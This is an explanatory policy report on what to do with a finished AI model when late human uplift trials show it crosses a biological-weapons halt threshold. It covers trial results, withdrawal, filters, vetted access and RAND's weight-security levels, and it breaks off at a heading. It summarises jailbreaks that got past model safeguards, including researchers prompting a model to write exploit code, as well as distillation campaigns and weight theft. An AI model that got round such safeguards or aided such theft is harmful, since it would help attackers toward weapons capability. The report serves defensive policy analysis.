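# What to do with a finished AI model when human trials later show it crosses a halt threshold

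## How a danger finding can arrive after training has finished

Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would require developers to stop training a model once tests show that it can help people make biological or chemical weapons. The halt threshold is the level of measured danger at which a rule or agreement would require training to stop. Such a rule is simplest to apply when the test results arrive before training ends.

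The most convincing tests are slow, however. Researchers give people a task, let some of them use the model, and compare the two groups' results. Preparing, running and analysing such a trial can take more than a year, and in that time a developer can finish a model, sell access to it and begin work on its replacement. If the result crosses the halt threshold after the model has finished training, an order to stop training comes too late for that model, and someone has to decide what to do with it.

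### What training leaves behind

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text by doing arithmetic with billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips, until the output becomes useful. Anyone with a copy of the file that stores them and enough computing power can run the model, which takes far less computing power than training it.

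Developers save copies of the weights during training, partly so that a hardware fault doesn't lose them the whole run. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a usable model. A checkpoint from late in the run may be almost as capable as the final model. It may also be less cautious, because developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests towards the end. Halting a run prevents further training but doesn't delete or change the checkpoints already saved.

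### Measuring whether a model helps

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. The comparison matters because a model adds little if a search engine would have found the same answer. An uplift trial assigns people to work with or without a model and compares their results. The better trials assign people at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

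Developers mostly rely on a quicker test, a proxy evaluation, which is typically a set of exam questions for the model alone. For some years, models' low scores on such questions helped to rule out danger. That had changed by early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. High scores don't show whether a person with no training could use the model's advice successfully in a laboratory.

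In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States tested for "real uplift", which they define as AI raising a beginner's practical skill enough to carry out a complex technical task competently. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups that small, the difference could easily be luck, and the staff helped people who got stuck. The team also warned that studies like this can take months to plan and run.

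### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of novices in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came in for 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using such models before being assigned to a group.

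The participants were given five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus cannot replicate by itself, which makes it safe to study. Participants had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

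Four of the 77 people with models managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. The trial therefore gave no sign of uplift on the main measure.

How reassuring that is depends on how few people succeeded. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, notes that with success rates near 6%, one or two lucky participants can swing the outcome. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would therefore probably have detected a very large effect but missed a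 moderate one.

The finer measures mostly favoured the models. Of the people who had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group did slightly worse at DNA assembly, 16% against 18%. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group completed the step in 21 cases. Afterwards, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that the model group's success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times that of the others. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a modest hindrance or a substantial benefit.

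### Why the models did not help more

The result had two popular explanations. One was that the obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people acquire only by doing it and that text cannot supply. If so, a better model should not change the result much. The other was that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice, in which case a better model could change the result a great deal.

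Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the conversation transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see which account fitted. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and did the analysis with researchers from RAND, the American policy research organisation. They concentrated on a stage of the DNA assembly task that needs no manual skill, which is working out on a computer which pieces to use and how to join them.

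Sixty people in the model group requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task, which made manual skill look like the bottleneck. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, with the right ones among them. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what each person used in the last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, and four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the rate the original count implied.

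The other 31 might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate of what beginners could do with a sound plan. Even so, much of the failure happened before manual skill mattered. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and the reanalysis showed how much these errors may have contributed to the failures.

The SecureBio and RAND researchers also compared the 2025 models with models from 2026. The newer models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. The researchers concluded that a future trial could find greater uplift. They compared only the models' advice, and nobody has yet shown that beginners succeed more often in a laboratory with the newer models. Still, the comparison weakens the case for treating the 2025 result as reassurance about later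 models, which customers may already be using by the time a slow trial produces results.

### How long it took

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before June 26, 2025 | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI release the models with which the trial begins |
| June 26, 2025 | Participants start work |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, and participants gain access |
| August 18, 2025 | Participants gain access to Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.1 |
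| August 22, 2025 | Last session |
| February 18, 2026 | Hong and colleagues date their paper |
| November 6, 2026 | Rodriguez and colleagues publish the reanalysis |

The paper came out nearly eight months after the first session, and the laboratory work took eight weeks of that time. Every model available on the first day had already finished training. The researchers would have known the outcome some time before publication, so a developer or government with an arrangement to see early results could have acted sooner, though still after the models were released.

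Preparing the trial took longer than running it. METR, one of whose researchers helped to lead the study, reports that the preparation occupied four people for over a year and included designing and piloting experiments, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting participants. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finalising a model's training and planning its release. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Money was a smaller obstacle, as the trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two well-known sets of biology exam questions.

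Some of this delay is avoidable. A team that has run one trial can run the next one faster, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. METR suggests running large trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, with quick tests of each model in between, calibrated partly against the trials. Even then, a model could be in use for months before a trial covered it. METR accepts this only where the release is meaningfully reversible, so that the developer can still tighten the safeguards if the result is bad, and where the danger in the meantime is tolerable.

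Developers can finish smaller trials before a release. Anthropic ran its own on Claude Opus 4, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift Anthropic found in people's ability to acquire bioweapons contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model. The paper also notes that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, for example eight to ten people. Such small samples give imprecise results, so developers have rarely had an answer that was both quick and reasonably precise.

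### A much larger effect at the computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, measured uplift on work that people can do entirely on a computer. Their 57 participants were all beginners in biology. Ten from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each typically completed one long task, either with or without models. The study used eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved.

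People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without models were available for four sets of questions, and beginners with models beat the experts on three. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so the assisted beginners still got most of the work wrong despite their large relative gain. The design also has weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, a few found some of the exam questions posted online, and most of the written answers came from only ten people. None of this seems enough to explain away a fourfold difference, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

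The two studies used much the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got very different numbers. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. Scale AI and SecureBio measured whether beginners could reach correct answers about biology. They have good evidence that models help a great deal with this, but none on whether the same people could carry out the work. Active Site measured laboratory work, which is closer to the danger that a halt threshold is meant to catch. Its team can probably rule out an average effect larger than about 2.6 times on a typical task, for that group of beginners with those models, but cannot settle whether a smaller effect exists.

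Neither experiment came close to testing a whole attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants in both experiments were also beginners. The effect on a trained biologist, who would need less help and could spot bad advice, might be larger or smaller.

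Anyone writing a halt threshold therefore has to specify the task, the people and the outcome as well as the number. A limit of "three times better with a model" would have triggered a halt based on the main estimate of the computer-based study, but not on the laboratory result. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people, which gives one indication of what a worrying laboratory result might look like. Their judgement was about a laboratory result, so the 4.16 from the computer-based study cannot be substituted for one.

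A released model might pass one trial and fail a later one, because the uplift it provides can increase even if its weights stay the same. On many of the tasks, the models alone did better than beginners working with them, which suggests that the beginners were not getting the most out of the models. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of an experiment. METR notes that users may be slow to learn to use a model well, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful.

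### What exists when the result appears

No uplift trial made public by early December 2026 has caused a developer or a government to halt training. No international agreement requiring such a halt is in force. The delay in the Active Site case is real, but a large trial that crosses an agreed halt threshold is still hypothetical.

If human trials showed that a finished model crossed a halt threshold, the developer would already have the final weights and probably a series of checkpoints. It would also have backups, perhaps in more than one place, and working copies in every data centre that serves the model, some of which may belong to other companies. Customers would have built products on the model and would notice if it disappeared. If the developer had published the weights, copies would also exist on computers it could not find.

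A successor might also be in training. Developers can start a new model from an old one's weights or train it on the old model's output, so the successor may well have inherited the ability that caused the alarm. A halt would stop the successor's training from going any further, but it would not deal with the model that people had tested.

For that model there are four options:

- **Withholding or withdrawal:** the developer does not release the model, or takes back access that it has already given.
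- **Stronger weight security:** the developer keeps the weights but adds protection against theft and unauthorised copying, which RAND grades on a scale from SL1 to SL5 according to the attackers that each level should stop.
- **Restricted internal use:** the developer limits what its own staff and systems may do with the model, whether or not the public has access.
- **Deletion:** the developer destroys the weights, including the checkpoints and backups from which it could restore them.

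A developer would probably need to combine the first three. Withdrawing a model from customers does not protect it from theft, and protecting it from theft does not limit what the company's own employees do with it. Deletion would make the others unnecessary if it reached every copy, but it would also be the only one of the four that the developer could not undo if a later trial showed that the first result was wrong.

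## Keep the model but withhold or withdraw it from the public

Uplift trials with beginners measure a danger that grows with the number of people the model helps. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would try to use a model to make a biological weapon. A service with 300 million users would have about 30 such people, while a list of 1,000 vetted scientists using the same weights would almost certainly have none. On this view, a developer that learns only after finishing a model that it crosses the halt threshold can remove most of the danger by cutting off public access.

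Anthropic has reasoned in a similar way. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly commits the company to safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. One of the policy's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. In its notes on the May 2025 revision, the company explained that this danger involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards and unlocks a wide range of forbidden answers, more likely to bring that about than theft of the model's weights.

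The company had an interest in this argument's conclusion, because it used the argument to justify narrowing its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The reasoning is still sound for the danger it describes, since a thief who keeps a model private adds a few users, while a jailbreak that spreads online could add thousands.

Withdrawing a model from the public also preserves its benefits. In June 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of vetted users a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had used the model to speed up parts of their drug design work about tenfold, and that nine of the 14 proteins in one study had yielded strong candidates. A developer that deleted such a model would lose these benefits. Keeping the model also lets the developer restore access if a larger trial has a different result.

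### An early plan for taking models back

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out what a developer could do about a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and found very little public work on the question at the time. They expected pre-release tests to miss some dangers, and others to appear later as users found ways to get more out of a model. They based their approach on how companies handle computer break-ins, which is to prepare a plan, watch for trouble, act on it, then repair the system and learn from what happened.

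A developer can take five kinds of action: block certain users or admit only approved ones, limit how often people use the model, restrict what it can do (by filtering its answers, for example), prohibit particular uses, or shut it down. Developers can combine these and apply the harsher ones to only some customers.

In their example for biological weapons, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or something harmless with similar abilities. The company calls an emergency meeting, then limits the model to an approved list of customers whose work is critical to safety and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. Because harmless designs count, and uplift trials use safe stand-ins for dangerous organisms, a strong result in a trial like Active Site's could arguably trigger this plan before anyone had misused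 the model.

### Filters on dangerous topics

The mildest measure leaves the model on sale and blocks some of its answers. Developers do this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and step in when the topic looks dangerous. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, it said it was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek the model's help and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore set the classifier to catch most requests about biology and chemistry.

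Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated more explicitly that the company's own assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. So at least one developer already sells a model that it would consider dangerous if it had no filters. By then the company had retrained the classifier, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now generally reach Fable 5, but requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design do not.

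Filters would be an adequate response to a bad trial result only if they worked well enough against the people in the trial. Active Site ran its trial with the filters switched off, so a developer could reasonably object that the public never had the model the researchers tested. That objection would have been weak in 2025, when most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little trouble with the safeguards.

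Filters have improved since. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. These results cover only the cybersecurity filters, and the launch announcement gives no comparable figures for biology. Anthropic also accepts that no model is likely to be completely resistant to jailbreaks.

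Its answer is to have the classifier also block requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past it reaches only those. This margin inconveniences harmless users. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, a pharmaphorum news report, describes a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the new model would pass their questions on some subjects to an older one.

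### Access for vetted users only

A developer can instead reserve the unfiltered model for people it has vetted. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could share a version with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as background checks, monitoring, secure accounts and stored logs, gave the same assurance.

Anthropic first took this approach on a large scale in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote in the model's system card, which reports its safety tests, that a large increase in capabilities had led it not to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their systems. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's plan to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards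 that could block their most dangerous outputs. He called the delay a reasonable trade-off.

That took about two months. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and the public version has the filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the version current in November 2026, with separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of hacking, and biology became a more prominent concern with Mythos 5. OpenAI also had a restricted release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

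How useful a withheld model is for research depends on how quickly researchers can be vetted for access. In August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting most biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models while it worked with the government on an access programme, which had only just enrolled its first participants. The people who pass such vetting are also mostly experts, and the trials covered only beginners.

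Attackers might also get in through an approved customer's account. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that wants to keep a dangerous model available to approved customers, but shuts it down completely after realising that hackers could break into those customers' accounts.

### A weaker model in its place

When the classifier stops a request to Fable 5, the user gets an answer from a less capable model, at first Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Anthropic considers this much better for customers than a refusal. A developer could make the same substitution for every request.

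Anthropic's 2025 policy provides for withdrawing a model as a last resort. The company promised to try quicker measures first, such as blocking answers or switching to a weaker model on one subject, and to choose the adequate measure that disrupted customers least. If none was adequate, it would replace the model with one below the danger threshold. The original could return once its safeguards met the required standard. Anthropic expected such withdrawals to be rare.

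When trial results arrive late, it is hard to know which older model is safe. If the Active Site trial had crossed a halt threshold, the models released since it began would have been suspect too. Developers would have had to go back to a model older than those in the trial, and that model might never have had a trial of its own. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a company might have to withdraw several previous versions when it was unclear whether the last one was safe. Customers would notice going back two generations much more than going back one.

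### The withdrawal of June 2026

A developer can fully withdraw a model that is already in use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

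According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported that the officials themselves had found ways round the safeguards. Anthropic later traced the order to work by researchers at Amazon, who, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

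The Amazon researchers showed only that the model would produce certain outputs, so this was not an uplift trial. The subject was cybersecurity, and the published accounts of the order do not mention biological or chemical weapons as a reason for it.

Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the demonstration code. If these results are right, the researchers had found a gap in Fable 5's filters but hardly any uplift, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison.

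Anthropic also objected to the standard the government had applied. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users, the whole industry would have to stop releasing new models. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

Access returned in stages. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that on June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, a little under three weeks after shutting it off. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week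 government standoff*.

In the meantime the company had trained a new classifier. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model from the entire public at very short notice if it controls the computers that run it. A late trial result would be harder to resolve than the Amazon report. Anthropic could answer one jailbreak by training a filter against it. But if a trial found that beginners did much better with a model, that would be evidence about the model's general ability, and the developer would have to show that its filters kept that ability from beginners. The most direct way to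 show this would be another trial, which could take months.

### Customers who depend on the model

O'Brien and colleagues pointed to two earlier withdrawals. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced made-up information. Neither had been available long enough for many people to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once customers had built products on it, since a shutdown could break those products, drive customers to less careful competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

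Fable 5 was also only three days old when it went offline, and customers could go back to Anthropic's earlier models. By the time a slow trial shows that a model crosses a halt threshold, the model might have been on sale for most of a year, and a hospital or an electricity company could have arranged its work around using it.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers prepare for a withdrawal by writing contracts that allow it and agreeing in advance on backup systems, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The company would contact safety-critical customers first and might compensate others for the lost service. They also suggest exempting emergencies from any guarantee of uninterrupted service, so that a developer doesn't feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back too soon. These steps would make a withdrawal less harmful, but the company would still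 lose money.

### Answers and abilities that have already spread

Cutting off access to a model does not remove answers that people have already saved. O'Brien and colleagues describe a user who has obtained a pathogen design and circulated it widely. The company can stop other people from getting similar help, but it cannot contain that design.

How much withdrawing a model reduces the risk depends on the kind of help a beginner needs. A person doing weeks of laboratory work may have to keep asking the model what went wrong, and would be worse off without it. But many of the failures that Rodriguez and colleagues traced in the Active Site trial were planning mistakes, and someone who saved a correct plan before the withdrawal could still use it and share it.

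The developer might not be able to find out who had such a file. Anthropic requires business customers to let it keep their traffic with its most capable models for 30 days, then deletes almost all of it. That is long enough to investigate a promptly reported jailbreak. But if trial results came out eight months after a model's release, most records of what business customers had asked in the first seven months would be gone.

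Other developers may also have used the answers to train their own models. This is called distillation, and it passes on some of the original model's abilities. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill its Claude models, and warns that the resulting systems could reach the public without proper safeguards. Fable 5 has a classifier for distillation too, and because Anthropic diverted most biology requests from the first day, anyone copying the model should have got little of its knowledge of biology. Copying would be a bigger problem for a model that had been on sale for months with light filters. Withdrawing that model would end the copying but would not affect models that other companies had already trained on its answers, and it is uncertain how much of its uplift those models would have picked up.

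### Released weights

None of these measures works on a model whose weights the developer has published. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their plan because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Users can also remove built-in refusals with a little extra training. Anthropic noted in its 2025 policy that, for this reason, a model with published weights might be unable to pass its tests of resistance to misuse.

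A rule that relied on withdrawing models when evidence came late would therefore have to stop developers from publishing the weights of models near the halt threshold, at least until the trial results were available. O'Brien and colleagues partly supported this. They recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, including when a partner company holds a copy of the weights, and that policymakers look into requiring such control for high-risk models.

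Withholding or withdrawing a model does little to protect anyone once a downloadable model gives beginners the same help. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to worry that freely available models would soon catch up with one they had withdrawn.

### Skilled attackers

The case for withdrawal is weaker if the main threat comes from a few capable actors. Anthropic has become more concerned about such actors since the May 2025 passage, which addressed a different danger. In its August 2026 explanation of the biology filters, it wrote about sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, which access to a leading model could speed up.

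Cutting the number of users from 300 million to 1,000 reduces the danger from states far less than proportionally, because a state needs only one person who can pass the vetting, or one successful theft of the weights, to gain access.

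## Keep the model under tighter security and limited internal use

A developer that withdraws a model from the public still has its weights, which someone could steal and run without filters or logs. The developer's employees may also be able to use a version with fewer safeguards than customers had.

Stealing a finished model is attractive because the thief avoids the expense of training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model, by contrast, cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words.

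### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and government specialists, and identified 38 ways attackers might try to steal weights. They then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The controls below are a small selection from their lists.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical controls |
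|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Two-step login, records of who had access, a commercial cloud provider's physical security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, tracking of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Central storage, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by more than one person |
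| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while the model is running |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equivalent to that for top-secret information |

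Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. The higher levels also require more independent layers of security in case one fails, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The SL4 limits on outgoing data rely on the size of the weights, which can be terabytes for a leading model. If the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, copying a single terabyte would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team time to notice. Written answers are so much smaller that they could still get through. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate work.

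The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some believed SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND's definitions reflect this uncertainty. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" the attackers assigned to that level, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

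RAND warns that SL4 may require changes to how data centres are set up and that some of the work for SL5 may take years, but it does not say how long each level would take to build. In mid-2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to the methods developers use to build models. It advises any developer that might eventually need the top two levels to start planning its buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, even if full implementation is years away.

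### The levels developers have reached

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, judges that leading developers are probably at about SL3, which should stop criminals but not states. An earlier commentary, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, gave lower estimates. It found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2.

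Neither estimate comes from an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) warns that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' security claims are accurate.

Anthropic has been more specific than most about which attackers it plans for. It first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to a model in May 2025. According to its 2025 policy, the security safeguards should protect the weights against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state-backed programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. They do not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

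ASL-3 covers theft by ordinary employees, but not by those who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so ASL-3 is narrower in this respect. The commentary on safeguards suggests that Anthropic may have made this exception because it could not have met the original standard in time. Anthropic's explanation, described earlier, was that theft by a few employees matters little when the main danger comes from large numbers of users.

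Anthropic excluded targeted state attacks for a different reason. It expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. A late trial result could contradict that, especially if the participants were trained biologists. The developer would then have gone months without securing the model against state attackers it could meaningfully help.

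### Security for models that help design new weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, distinguishes two risks involving chemical and biological weapons. The first is that a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make existing types of weapon. The second is that a model helps a well-resourced team develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to Covid-19 or worse. The team Anthropic has in mind has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, but without the model it would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

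For models that help design new weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to make a strong case that neither use of its products nor theft of the weights would significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe involving such weapons. It expects this to require roughly SL4 security, depending on the strongest plausible attackers. For models that only help with existing kinds of weapon, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft.

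Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone. For the more dangerous models, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extend them to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the threat. The company argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

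Anthropic took a stricter position in 2025. It expected to require a higher standard, ASL-4, for models that substantially helped moderately resourced state weapons programmes. ASL-4 security was meant to protect against theft by states. If the SL3 estimate is right, the industry's security is one level below what Anthropic now recommends for such models.

The published uplift trials tested beginners, so a bad result from a similar trial would put a model in Anthropic's less demanding category. The same model might also be able to replace a leading specialist, but a trial with beginners could not show that. A developer with only this result would know that its model was dangerous, but not whether it needed protection from criminals or from states.

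### Raising security after the result

If a developer at SL3 receives a late trial result and decides that the model needs SL4, it first has to find every copy. RAND considers five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, the company's own use, sale over the internet, and machines run by another organisation. All five need good security, because a thief only has to take the file from one of them. Withdrawing the model helps, because the developer can then erase the copies that served customers, but it still has to find the backups, the checkpoints and any copies that researchers made for their own experiments.

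Better security also cannot undo an earlier theft, and the developer may not know whether one has happened. According to RAND, most advanced hacking groups go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If a model spent eight months at SL3 before the upgrade, a capable state could have taken the weights in that time, and finding no sign of a break-in would be weak evidence that it had not.

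The developer cannot reach top-level security in a few weeks. It can change passwords and remove people's access in a day, but new buildings, specialised hardware and thorough staff vetting take much longer. RAND considers even a few years a short time for an organisation to move up several security levels.

### A single isolated network

A developer can tighten security faster by protecting a much smaller system. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if a model needed ASL-3 security that the company could not provide immediately, the company could move the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network that met the standard by itself. Anthropic said it would delete the weights if no such temporary measure was adequate.

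A small network has fewer machines, programs and people to check, so a developer can secure it sooner than it could secure the whole company. RAND uses the same idea at SL5, where a completely isolated network holds all weights except those of models in production use. But isolation is only one of the SL5 measures, and a hastily built network would probably lack many of the others. Anthropic proposed its version for ASL-3, not for protection against states.

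Isolation is more practical for a withdrawn model than for one on sale. Customers expect a commercial model to be online all the time, which RAND identifies as a serious constraint on isolating it. If nobody needs to use the withdrawn model, the developer can store its few terabytes of data on disconnected drives at little cost. If researchers still need it, the isolated network must also contain enough specialised chips to run it, and the developer can't use those chips for anything else.

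The model would also be less useful to the researchers. They would have to work in a secured room and, at the highest security level, under supervision. The model could not search the web or operate outside software, so it could do little of the work that people now give to AI agents. Repairs would take longer, because SL5 prohibits connecting an outside device to the network even to fix a critical fault. These restrictions might be acceptable for a few months while the developer waited for a second trial, but over several years they would give the company a strong reason to loosen the rules.

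A secure network also does not contain abilities that others have already extracted through distillation, which does not require the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale campaigns to extract abilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

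Knowledge of how to build the model is even harder to secure than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can be kept on a few secured servers, while methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned the methods could build a similar model without stealing anything from the isolated network.

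### Known leaks and unauthorised access

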